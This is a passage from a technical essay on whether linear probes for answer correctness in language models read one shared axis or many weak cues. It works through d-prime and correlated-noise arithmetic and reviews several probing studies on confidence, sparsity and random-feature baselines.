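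Finding a direction cannot decide between these hypotheses, because every linear probe outputs exactly one. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be directions that read individual cues from an activation h, and let b₁, b₂ and so on be the weights that a probe gives them. Then

b₁(u₁·h) + b₂(u₂·h) + … = (b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + …)·h

The right-hand side is the dot product of a single vector with the activation. The same is true for two thousand cues, or for a probe that sums separate directions for separate subject areas.

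### How weak cues add up

Scale each cue so that its standard deviation within a class is 1, and let dᵢ be the gap between its class means, which is then its d-prime. If a probe gives cue i the weight wᵢ, the gap in the total score is the sum of wᵢdᵢ. When the cues are independent within each class, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of wᵢ². Hence

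d′ = Σ wᵢdᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is largest when each weight is proportional to the gap in its cue. Setting wᵢ = dᵢ gives

d′ = √(Σ dᵢ²)

A score can have a d-prime of 2.0 because of one cue with a d-prime of 2.0, or because of a hundred independent cues with a d-prime of 0.2 each, since √(100 × 0.04) = 2. Each weak cue has an AUROC of only 0.56 alone, but together they reach 0.92. If the cues are normally distributed, the two cases give identical histograms once the scores are on the same scale. Even if the cues aren't normally distributed, the sum of many small independent ones is close to normal by the central limit theorem.

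A typical correctness probe needs far fewer than a hundred cues. About 35 independent cues of this strength give an AUROC of 0.80, and 12 give 0.69. An activation with 4,096 coordinates can easily hold that many.

Neuroscientists use the same rule to estimate how much a group of neurons reveals about what an animal sees. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* measures how well a linear decoder distinguishes two directions of motion, using a form of Fisher information closely related to d-prime. When two groups of neurons are uncorrelated, their information adds.

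### Noise that the cues share

The hundred cues reach 2.0 only if they are independent within each class. Suppose instead that every pair has the same within-class correlation ρ, and that each cue has a d-prime of d. The best probe then weights them equally. The gap in the sum of k cues is kd. Its variance is k, from the cues themselves, plus k(k − 1)ρ from the pairs. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

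d′ = d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With k = 100, d = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the combined separation is 0.61, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.92 for uncorrelated cues. A correlation of 0.1 is small, since one cue then accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance in another. It lowers the AUROC this much because a hundred cues form 4,950 pairs.

| Number of cues, each with a d-prime of 0.2 | d-prime of the sum if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.01 | If ρ = 0.1 |
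|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 6.32 | 1.91 | 0.63 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.00 | 0.63 |

With any positive correlation of this kind, the separation has a ceiling of d/√ρ. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* gives a general version, which it credits to Moreno-Bote and colleagues. If I₀ is the information that a group of neurons would carry without the shared noise, and ε is the strength of that noise, then the information that remains is

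I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

This never exceeds 1/ε, however many neurons there are. If we replace information with squared d-prime and ε with ρ/d², we get back the formula for k cues.

The ceiling depends on the pattern of the noise as well as its size. It appears when the noise shifts the cues in the same proportions as a change from wrong to right would. If shared noise has a different pattern, a probe can subtract it, and the correlation can even improve the separation.

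A common source produces the harmful pattern. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that neurons in the cortex receive their input from a smaller population, so they inherit its noise along with its signal. The inherited noise "looks exactly like the signal", and recording from more cortical neurons doesn't average it away. Readouts of a single correctness variable would have the same problem, because if the variable is high for a particular wrong answer, every readout tends to be high too.

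### Comparing readouts within each class

The inherited noise gives a prediction that separates the two hypotheses. Suppose the axis *a* has a within-class standard deviation of 1 and a gap of D between the class means. Each readout is a mixture of *a* and private noise eᵢ, scaled so that its own within-class standard deviation is also 1:

rᵢ = λᵢa + √(1 − λᵢ²) × eᵢ

The d-prime of this readout is dᵢ = λᵢD. Two readouts have only *a* in common, so their within-class correlation is λᵢλⱼ, or

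within-class correlation = dᵢdⱼ / D²

For example, suppose two readouts each have a d-prime of 1.2. If both are noisy measurements of one axis with a d-prime of 1.5, their scores should have a correlation of 0.64 among right answers alone, and the same among wrong answers. If they measure independent cues, the correlation should be zero in both groups. Adding the two scores should raise the AUROC from 0.80 for one readout to 0.83 if they share the axis, or to 0.88 if they are independent.

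A researcher has to calculate the correlation between readouts separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose two readouts are independent within each group and each have a d-prime of 1.2. If the researcher pools equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the readouts will have a correlation of 0.26 because both tend to be higher for right answers.

With more than two readouts, a single shared axis also predicts a pattern in the correlations: the readouts with the largest d-primes should correlate most strongly with each other. Readouts that all respond to question length, in a dataset where length is unrelated to correctness, will also be correlated, but the sizes of those correlations will not follow the d-primes.

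#### Choosing the readouts

The individual coordinates of an activation are not suitable readouts. An activation might have a single axis with a d-prime of 2 and noise that is equally strong in all directions. If we rotate the coordinate system so that the axis points equally along all 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate has a d-prime of 2/64, or about 0.03, and the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class. They look like 4,096 independent weak cues, although the rotation changes only how we label positions in the space.

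The reverse rotation turns a hundred independent cues into one strong coordinate. With noise like this, we can't tell from the distribution of activations on one dataset whether there is one strong signal or many weak ones. Telling them apart requires more evidence, such as inputs that change one cue and leave the others alone, other datasets, or interventions on the model.

Probes trained on different datasets are better readouts, but they may use the same cues. If two probes each add up 100 equally weighted independent cues and share 30 of them, their within-class correlation is 0.3 without any shared axis. If they share all 100, they are the same direction and the correlation is 1. The test is therefore most informative when the training sets have little in common except correctness. For example, one probe could be trained on arithmetic problems and the other on questions about birth years,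 with the correlation computed on a third set of questions.

#### Reading the correlation

A high correlation has other possible explanations. Famous people may tend to appear in ordinarily worded questions, which would correlate the two cues in the data even if no part of the model combines them. Wrong labels can also produce a correlation. If 10 per cent of the labels in each class are wrong, two independent cues with a true d-prime of 1.2 have a within-class correlation of about 0.11, because the mislabelled cases in each class tend to be high on both cues or low on both.

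A low correlation between readouts is evidence against a shared axis, unless the axis separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly and the readouts are noisy. Such readouts share little variation within each class. With D = 10, for example, two readouts with a d-prime of 1.2 would have a correlation of only 0.014, but combining more readouts should bring the separation close to perfect. If the AUROC levels off at 0.8 while the correlations stay near zero, neither a nearly perfect axis nor a large supply of independent cues explains the result, and the most likely explanation is that there are no new cues left for the probes to use.

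Separate directions may also be related without sharing one axis. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied a small transformer trained on 20 million Othello games. Ordinary linear probes for the board use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (empty, current player's piece, opponent's piece). They trained a different probe with one vector for each square and one for each state. It turns the activation into a matrix B, then scores square s and state c as r·B·f, where r is the vector for s and f is the vector for c.

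This probe used 52 numbers per square and two per state, and reached 99 per cent accuracy with about 58 per cent as many parameters as the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size gave 85 per cent accuracy. The 192 directions could also be recovered almost exactly from slightly larger versions of the new probe. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself stores the board this way. Still, the result leaves open a third possibility, that directions for correctness in different subjects are combinations of a smaller set of parts, rather than copies of one axis or unrelated cues.

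### Accuracy against the number of coordinates

Another approach is to limit how many coordinates a probe may use. If a probe works with only one coordinate, it cannot be adding up signals from many. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text and the occupation of a person, but not correctness.

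They probed the neurons in the feed-forward layers, taking each neuron's output just after its nonlinear function. Trying every subset of neurons would take far too long, so they kept the neurons whose averages differed most between the classes, trained a probe on them, dropped those with the smallest weights, and retrained on the rest. They repeated this to reduce the number of neurons from 256 to 1. At each step they used held-out data to measure the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are genuine with the share of genuine cases that the probe flags.

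Probes could detect some features from a single neuron. For instance, one neuron was active almost only in French text. Setting such a neuron to zero raised prediction loss on French by 8 per cent in the smallest model, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest. One neuron can therefore be enough for a probe even when the model has other ways of doing the same job.

Detecting other features took a few neurons together. Three neurons in one layer responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. This is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A probe's sum can recover one feature spread across several neurons, so the fact that a probe needs several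 coordinates doesn't prove that there are several cues.

The opposite case is composition, where a broad label covers several narrower features. A probe for athletes might add up neurons for soccer, baseball and hockey. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together. If just one neuron is active for each athlete, the label is a union of separate categories, and those neurons are negatively correlated within the athlete class. The check fails for features that combine by intersection. A label such as "living female soccer player" might need three neurons active together, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer.

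#### The choice of basis

The shape of the curve also depends on which coordinates the researcher counts. Any linear probe needs only one coordinate if the researcher rotates the activations so that the probe's direction becomes the first coordinate. This is a serious problem for most correctness probes because they use the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that, apart from quirks of training, a model would work just as well if its residual stream were rotated. There is therefore no reason to expect one feature per coordinate.

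Feed-forward neurons are different because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. To test whether this matters, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the neuron activations by random matrices and compared the best 50 coordinates before and after. The original neurons identified compound words better than the random combinations did. Test loss fell steadily as the number of neurons increased, then stopped improving at a distinct kink, which they thought might indicate how many neurons the model uses for the feature.

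Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary, provide another set of coordinates. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as these learned dictionaries. Neurons are therefore a sensible starting point for a sparse probe of correctness, with random rotations as the control. If the probe's performance rose much faster as neurons were added than as rotated coordinates were added, that would show that correctness lines up with units the model computes. A slow rise in both would be ambiguous, since either one axis that doesn't align with individual coordinates or many weak cues could produce it.

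Model size also complicates comparisons. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but some features showed no change. A larger model may also split one feature into several, with separate neurons for abbreviations and shouting instead of one for capital letters. The curve would then show more neurons because the model makes finer distinctions, not because its representation is weaker.

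### When one projection matches the full probe

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) offers a more direct argument for a single direction. The study used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation. Its labels were task types, not correctness. The dataset contained 200 mathematics problems, which Nabi calls reasoning-oriented, and 200 trivia questions, which represent factual recall.

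Nabi scored each prompt by projecting the activation at its last token onto the difference of means. At the best layer, this gave an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.75 per cent, or one error in 400. A logistic regression using all 1,024 coordinates got the same results at its own best layer. Nabi reasons that if the distinction were spread over several weakly correlated directions, such as length, vocabulary and task format, the full probe would combine them and beat any single projection. It didn't, so Nabi takes the matching results as evidence against several directions.

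The argument fails because the full probe is also a single projection. It computes w·h + b, where w is one vector with 1,024 entries. Nabi also tested the projection onto w and counted it as matching the probe's performance, but the two must have the same AUROC at a given layer because dividing w by its length and dropping the constant b doesn't change the order of the scores.

Comparing the full probe with the difference of means is less circular, but it doesn't show how many directions there are either. The difference of means already contains every cue, each weighted by the gap between its class averages. For independent cues with equal noise, those are the best possible weights. A hundred such cues, each with a d-prime of 0.2, would therefore give both methods the same AUROC, 0.92. Conversely, the full probe can beat the difference of means when there is only one signal, if it can use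 another coordinate to cancel noise. The comparison measures whether correcting for correlated noise helps, and in this case it couldn't show even that, because both methods had reached the maximum.

Nabi's controls are more informative about where the separation comes from:

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length alone, before matching for length | 96.5% | 0.99 |
| Prompt length alone, after matching | 64.8% | 0.66 |
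| Word counts, after matching | 96.0% | 0.99 |
| Full probe with shuffled labels | 48.8% | 0.48 |
| Difference of means, best layer | 99.75% | 1.00 |

Length was such a strong cue in the original data that Nabi rebuilt the dataset, using more sources and matching the two groups by prompt length. The word-count classifier still did nearly as well as the probes, with an AUROC of 0.99. It uses no language model and adds up word counts, giving less weight to words that appear in many of the texts, so it is an aggregate of separate cues. Nabi treats the classifier's performance as a central limitation and claims only that one direction separates these groups of tasks.

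#### The direction changes after training

Nabi then compared the original model with a public version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The same 400 prompts were still almost perfectly separable, with an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.5 per cent, but the direction had changed. The cosine between the old and new difference-of-means directions averaged 0.45 over layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, and the logistic-regression directions gave almost the same result. In the middle layers the cosine fell to 0.17.

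These results do not conflict, because Nabi fitted a new direction to each model before measuring its AUROC. They show that a direction from one version of a model may not still work in the next, but not what changed between versions. Training could have rotated one axis, changed the relative strength of many cues, or changed the whole activation space, including directions unrelated to the task. Nabi notes that distinguishing the last possibility from the others would require comparing task directions with unrelated ones, which the study did not do.

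Even within one model, several directions performed equally well. Around layer 15, the difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.75, although both had an AUROC at or near 1.00. Nabi takes this to mean that near-perfect classification doesn't identify a unique direction. One way to look for others is to erase the direction already found and fit a new probe to what remains.

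### Linear readout from random features

A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) proves a version of this from older results on random features, which are functions of the input with randomly drawn parameters, such as cosines with random frequencies. Each feature is only loosely related to the quantity the probe is meant to predict, so the probe's success is an extreme case of combining many weak signals.

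The proof works like an opinion poll. Suppose the target z(x) equals the average of β × ψ(x) over all possible random features ψ, where each feature has its own coefficient β. Draw d features at random, multiply each by its coefficient, and take the average. This is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear probe can compute it. Like any sample average, it approaches the true average as d grows. If no feature ever exceeds K in size, and the mean square of the coefficients is at most R², then

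expected squared error ≤ K²R² / d

For k targets, the bound on the total squared error is k times as large. By Markov's inequality, kK²R²/(εδ) features are enough to keep this error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For example, if k = 1, K = 1, R = 3 and ε = δ = 0.1, 900 random features keep the squared error below 0.1 with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

R measures how complicated the target is for this family of features. The theorem requires R to be finite, but R may be far too large for the theorem to matter in practice. Whether a model gets a birth year right depends partly on which facts it has learned, and random functions of the question could capture that only through things like word choice. So the theorem is no reason to dismiss correctness probes in general, but it does suggest that running the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights would be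 a useful control.

Kutluozen and colleagues compared probes on trained and randomly initialized image models. They generated 10,000 artificial scenes in each of two visual styles, with four people and two animals in every scene, and probed for the figures' 12 position coordinates. The probe on the trained model, DINOv3-B/16, reached an R² of 0.91, explaining 91 per cent of the variance in position. The probe on a copy with random weights reached 0.66. Training clearly added linearly readable information, but much of the probe's success didn't depend on training.

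### How much of the activation a factor occupies

Kutluozen and colleagues define a standard stricter than probe accuracy, which they call a linear world model. An activation meets it for a given set of factors if it is a linear function of those factors, plus a constant and a small remainder. The factors must account for most of the variation in the activation, so it isn't enough that a probe can recover them. They propose three tests of this standard.

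Reverse predictivity turns the probe around. Instead of predicting the factors from the activation, it predicts the activation from the factors and reports the share of variance explained:

reverse R² = variance that is linear in the factors / total variance

A network can have a perfect forward score and a tiny reverse score. If k factors each have their own coordinate with variance 1, and M other coordinates each have variance s², a probe recovers the factors exactly, but the reverse R² is k/(k + s²M). The reverse score also has a ceiling, because k factors can't explain more variance than the k largest principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report it as a fraction of that ceiling.

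Spectral concentration uses only the largest principal components, as many as there are independent factors. After rescaling them to equal variance, it measures how much of each is linear in the factors. The remaining test, out-of-distribution generalisation, checks whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

The researchers first checked the tests on a simulation with two known factors. They passed the factors through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small neural network, which either kept its random weights or was trained to output the factors. In the table, the simulated networks have 1,024 features.

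| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Simulated, trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DINOv3-B/16, random weights | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| DINOv3-B/16, trained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Reverse R² differed between the simulated networks, even though forward R² did not. Without the penalty, a trained network still had a forward R² of 1.00, but its reverse R² was 0.78. Trained DINOv3-B/16 fell between the extremes, at about 31 per cent of its ceiling, compared with 4 per cent for the random copy.

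To test out-of-distribution generalisation, the researchers trained a probe on scenes in one visual style and tested it on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.46 for trained DINOv3-B/16 and 0.10 for its random copy. The gap was much smaller for the image model CLIP, at 0.34 for the trained network and 0.31 for the random copy. For ResNet-50, the random copy did better than the trained network, with 0.46 against 0.27.

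High reverse scores can also mislead. On dSprites, a set of simple images of single shapes, DINOv3-B/16 had a reverse R² of 0.61 with random weights and 0.09 when trained, although the trained model had the higher forward R² (0.42 compared with 0.16). In images this simple, a few factors such as position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, and a random network that stays close to its input keeps that variation. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a linear world model of the chosen factors.

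#### What a low score leaves open

A low reverse R² does not rule out a coherent axis for correctness. If an activation has 4,096 coordinates, each with a within-class variance of 1, an axis with a d-prime of 2 could lie along one of them. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gap between the classes adds a variance of 1 to a total of 4,096. The reverse R² is therefore about 0.0002, even though the axis gives an AUROC of 0.92. Replacing the axis with a hundred independent cues, each with a d-prime of 0.2, adds the same total variance and gives the same score. Neither dividing by the ceiling nor measuring spectral concentration distinguishes the two cases, because one is a rotation of the other.

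Kutluozen and colleagues say that reverse predictivity and spectral concentration underrate factors with low variance and factors in superposition, and that transfer tests and sparse autoencoders are better at finding them. A factor that a network encodes faithfully along a curve also gets a low score, because the tests are linear. Scores also vary with model size. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model they tested, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A factor may therefore be easier to decode from a larger model even though it accounts for a smaller share of the model's activations. A language model's residual stream carries grammar, topic and much else besides correctness, so both hypotheses predict a low reverse score.

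## Measured scores for right and wrong answers

AUROCs for correctness directions mostly lie between 0.6 and 0.9. Either one noisy axis or many weak cues could produce these values, so it is more useful to check which answers get the highest and lowest scores, and whether a simpler predictor does as well, than to look at the AUROC alone.

### Scores taken before the model answers

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide the fullest set of measurements, from six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference-of-means direction from activations at the last token of each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. They then applied that direction, unchanged, to five other datasets, which cover the countries cities are in, notable people's birth years, arithmetic, winners of Olympic events, and school maths word problems (the GSM8K dataset).

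Two baselines did not use the model's activations. The first was a separate classifier that used an embedding of the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. An embedding is a vector that summarises the text, and this one did not come from the model under test. The second baseline was the percentage the model gave when the researchers asked how confident it was that it could answer correctly.

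| Dataset | Direction, Llama 3.3 70B | Question classifier, same model | Stated confidence, same model | Direction, range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.734–0.826 |
| Cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.732–0.880 |
| Notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.680–0.825 |
| Arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.782–0.858 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.586–0.770 |
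| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.499–0.601 |

On the trivia questions, the question classifier beat the direction for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, and even for that model a classifier built from decision trees reached 0.853. Someone without access to a model's activations can therefore predict its success on trivia better than this direction does. This advantage disappears on new datasets. The tree-based classifier for Llama 3.3 70B fell to 0.516 on birth years, and the direction beat both baselines on cities and notable people for all six models. These new datasets provide the evidence for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' conclusion that the signal is internal to the model.

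Stated confidence beat the direction in only three of the 36 comparisons. Two were on GSM8K, where the direction did little better than chance. The third was for Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, so that model's stated confidence contains some information about its chance of being correct that the trivia direction captures less well.

On GSM8K, the direction performed close to chance for most models. The example answers in the prompt gave only a final number, and the models got between 10.7 and 44.3 per cent of the problems right. The activations do contain some information about success on these problems, since a direction trained on GSM8K itself classified 67 per cent of them correctly for Llama 3.3 70B. The choice of layer also contributed to the poor result. The researchers used layer 76 of 80 because it worked best on trivia, while at layer 32 the AUROC was 0.625 on GSM8K and 0.979 on arithmetic.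 Both figures are somewhat optimistic because layer 32 was the best layer for each dataset.

Of the six datasets, arithmetic needed the most trivia questions in training before performance levelled off. The researchers suspect that arithmetic errors are so varied that averaging out their differences takes many examples.

### From AUROC to overlap

If the scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, d-prime, the distance between their means in standard deviations, is √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC). Llama 3.3 70B's AUROC of 0.826 on trivia then corresponds to a d-prime of 1.33, and its 0.880 on cities to 1.66. About 9 per cent of wrong trivia answers and 5 per cent of wrong city answers would score above the average right answer.

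The published accuracies allow a check on the assumption of normal curves. With a d-prime of 1.33, a threshold midway between the means should classify 74.7 per cent of answers correctly, and the measured figure is 75.0. For the other five models, the predicted and measured accuracies on trivia also agree to within half a percentage point. (The published figures appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, because a useless classifier gets 50 per cent even on GSM8K, where most answers are wrong.)

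On other datasets, scores often still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the threshold no longer separates the two well. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, an AUROC of 0.835 should allow an accuracy of about 75 per cent, but the trivia threshold gives 52 per cent. For Ministral 8B on cities, the AUROC is 0.840, but the trivia threshold gives exactly 50 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for a direction and threshold fitted to cities. Some difference between the datasets has moved nearly all the scores to one side of the threshold, whether the answers were right or wrong. It could be the topic, the wording or a real difference in the model's confidence.

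### Is the score a measure of confidence?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction may measure confidence. That would explain why "I don't know" replies scored even lower than wrong attempts, since a model would decline to answer only when its confidence was very low.

Among Mistral 7B's right answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and those for the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith scored lowest. We would expect this if the scores measured confidence, since a model is likely to be more confident about Darwin's birth year than Carter's.

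The near misses among high-scoring wrong answers are weaker evidence, because the printed examples don't show the pattern clearly. One high-scoring error put A. A. Milne's birth ten years late, in 1892 instead of 1882, while a low-scoring error, for the wrestler Yokozuna, was off by only six years. In the other high-scoring error, for Kazimir Malevich, the reference year is itself wrong. Plotting score against the size of the error for all the wrong answers would be a much better test than a few examples.

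Milne and Malevich are also well known, so high scores seem to go with fame among wrong answers as well as right ones. This would happen if the score measures confidence, but also if it measures how familiar the person is, even if the model has no internal estimate of whether it knows the date. Researchers could test this by asking several questions about the same person, some much harder than others. The score should fall on the harder questions if it measures confidence and stay about the same if it measures familiarity.

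Another possible explanation for the low scores of the "I don't know" replies is that they counted as wrong answers in training, so any difference between declining and answering could have pulled the direction towards it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that refusing is a decision the model makes, so its late activations must encode it in some form. A model need not represent correctness, which is a relation between an answer and the world. In that study, activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. Recomputing the trivia direction without the "I don't know" replies would show whether they still score lowest.

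The AUROC alone is not enough to tell whether the score reflects graded confidence. The earlier example of graded confidence, with chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1, has an AUROC of 0.833 and an accuracy of 75 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B's figures on trivia are similar, at 0.826 and 75.0 per cent, but two normal curves fit them equally well. The score does not perfectly match the model's true chance of success, because no other predictor based on the question could rank answers better than that chance, and the tree-based classifier ranked them better than the direction did. The score could still be a noisy measure of confidence, or an accurate measure of confidence that is often misplaced.

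Asking the model each question many times would test more directly whether the score measures confidence. If it does, the score should rise with the share of right answers, even after removing every question the model declines to answer. A flat relationship would be strong evidence that the score does not measure confidence.

On a single confidence scale, answers with equal scores should also be right equally often across datasets, whether they are about trivia or cities. The failed thresholds raise doubts about this, although they might reflect overconfidence on some datasets. The result on GSM8K is also ambiguous, because a model can be confident and wrong. A useful test there would compare problems on which the model gives the same answer every time with problems on which its answers vary. A confidence score should be higher for the consistent answers, even if many of them are wrong.

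### Right answers compared with wrong answers and with none

The choice of comparison class can matter more than how consistent a direction looks. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) had models read a question and a candidate answer from a multiple-choice test, then recorded the activation at the last token. The models did not write these answers, so the label is closer to whether a statement is true than to whether a model's own output is correct.

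For each of 50 questions, they scaled the activations to length one and calculated two displacements:

from no answer: h(question, right answer) − h(question, blank)

from wrong answers: h(question, right answer) − average h(question, wrong answer)

Averaging each kind of displacement over the 50 questions gives two directions. The researchers measured consistency with a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the length of the average displacement by the standard deviation of a typical coordinate across questions. They then used each direction to answer ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, by choosing the answer with the highest projection onto it.

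| Model | Signal-to-noise, from no answer | Signal-to-noise, from wrong answers | Accuracy, from no answer | Accuracy, from wrong answers | Accuracy, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.4 | 8.1 | 26.1% | 44.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 49.4 | 9.0 | 35.1% | 61.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.2 | 10.1 | 27.6% | 66.5% | 44.4% |

The first direction is several times more consistent, but for two of the models it does little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Adding an answer to a question moves the activation in much the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. Subtracting the wrong answers cancels this movement, which dominates the first direction but doesn't help to choose between candidates because it adds about the same amount to each one's score.

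The signal-to-noise ratio is also hard to interpret because noise alone gives a value well above zero. The average of 50 random displacements in d coordinates has a length of about √(d/50) standard deviations. That is 6.4 for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 coordinates, and 9.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096. The measured ratios were not much higher, at 8.1 and 11.2. Armstrong and colleagues took the increase between models as a sign of a stronger signal, but much of it comes from the extra coordinates. Accuracy on held-out questions is better evidence, and it also rose, from 44.7 to 59.0 per cent.

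The researchers also tested the second direction as an error detector, scoring 1,999 question-and-answer pairs one at a time with Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Its AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the log-probability of the answer. Right answers averaged 0.0255 and wrong ones −0.0084, with a standard deviation of about 0.048 in both groups. The d-prime is therefore 0.0339/0.048, or about 0.7. If answers scoring below zero were flagged, 85 per cent of them would be wrong, but 75 per cent of all the candidates were wrong.

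The direction failed on answers the model wrote. On TriviaQA, the researchers generated five answers per question and kept the one with the highest projection. Accuracy was 35.3 per cent, compared with 36.0 for the model's default answer and 46.7 for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute the failure to the difference in format between short multiple-choice options and free text.

#### Compared with the model's output

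Armstrong and colleagues argue that activations contain more information about correctness than the output reflects. Their largest gains over log-probability came on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. A direction fitted to 50 of its questions identified the right answer 72 to 81 per cent of the time across five models, compared with 29 to 40 per cent for log-probability. Log-probability is a weak baseline on such questions because it gives higher scores to confident answers, which are often wrong.

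The researchers compared the direction with only one output score, the answer's length-adjusted log-probability. The claim about unused information depends on that baseline, because a better output score might close the gap, but the contrast between the two directions does not.

Other recent results suggest that activations often add little information beyond the output. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3 per cent of the probe signal on average across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to information from the output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060.

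### When the signal appears

A probe that works only after the model has stated its answer may be checking that answer instead of predicting success. Several 2026 studies took readings earlier.

#### Option by option

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, gave two models four-option school science questions and probed the activation at the line break after each option. The probe predicted whether that option was correct. Its predictions were weak in early layers, improved through the middle of the network and stayed strong to the end. Because a token cannot attend to later ones, a reading taken after the second option cannot depend on the third or fourth. The models therefore seem to evaluate each option as they process it.

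The subject of the assessment is less clear, because Wong and colleagues describe the label both as the correct option and as the option the model will select. These are the same whenever the model is right, so only results on the questions it gets wrong could show whether the probe tracks the correct option or the model's choice. The study doesn't report those results separately.

A second probe identified the winning option. Its position in the list was readable in the middle layers just after the last option, but the letter the model would output was readable only close to the answer. To confirm this, the researchers shuffled the letters and left the option texts in place. The probe at the end of the list could still find the winning position but not its new letter. A model can therefore have selected an option before its activations show which letter it will output.

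Wong and colleagues also copied the per-option projection from one run of a question into another run with the letters rearranged. Copying between options with the same letter restored 87 per cent of the original preference for the answer letter in Llama-3.2-3B and 45 per cent in Qwen3-8B, while copying between options with the same content restored almost none. A direction trained to detect correct options therefore seems partly tied to the letters, which is a reason not to call it a pure correctness axis.

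#### Early in the reasoning

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times per token. Earlier versions of the paper called the probe's readings "strictly pre-answer". The November 2026 version withdraws that description because an audit found that, for 56 per cent of the answers, the text the probe read already stated the correct conclusion.

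The new test uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and leaves out responses in which a detector finds an answer within those tokens. On synthetic logic puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 for predicting whether the final answer would be right, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.0. The model's confidence in the tokens it had written had an AUROC of 0.515.

Much of this could come from question difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, the probe scored 0.683, while token confidence and simple facts about the puzzle, such as proof length, scored 0.681. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the 95 per cent interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, which includes zero.

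Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle to remove differences in difficulty. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74 per cent of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52 per cent for the baseline. This is valuable evidence because no fixed property of the question can explain it, but it doesn't show that the probe reads a variable for correctness. In most pairs, the wrong attempt committed to an answer first. Across all 237 pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 76 per cent of the time when the wrong attempt committed first, but only 52 per cent of the time otherwise, so it may be detecting early commitment to an answer.

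A classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, choosing correctly in 75 per cent of the 73 pairs. On GSM8K the probe chose correctly in 53 per cent of pairs, which is consistent with chance. Kirin also cites Sun and colleagues, who found that right and wrong solutions have similar activations in the early steps of reasoning and separate in the later ones.

#### Through loops and layers

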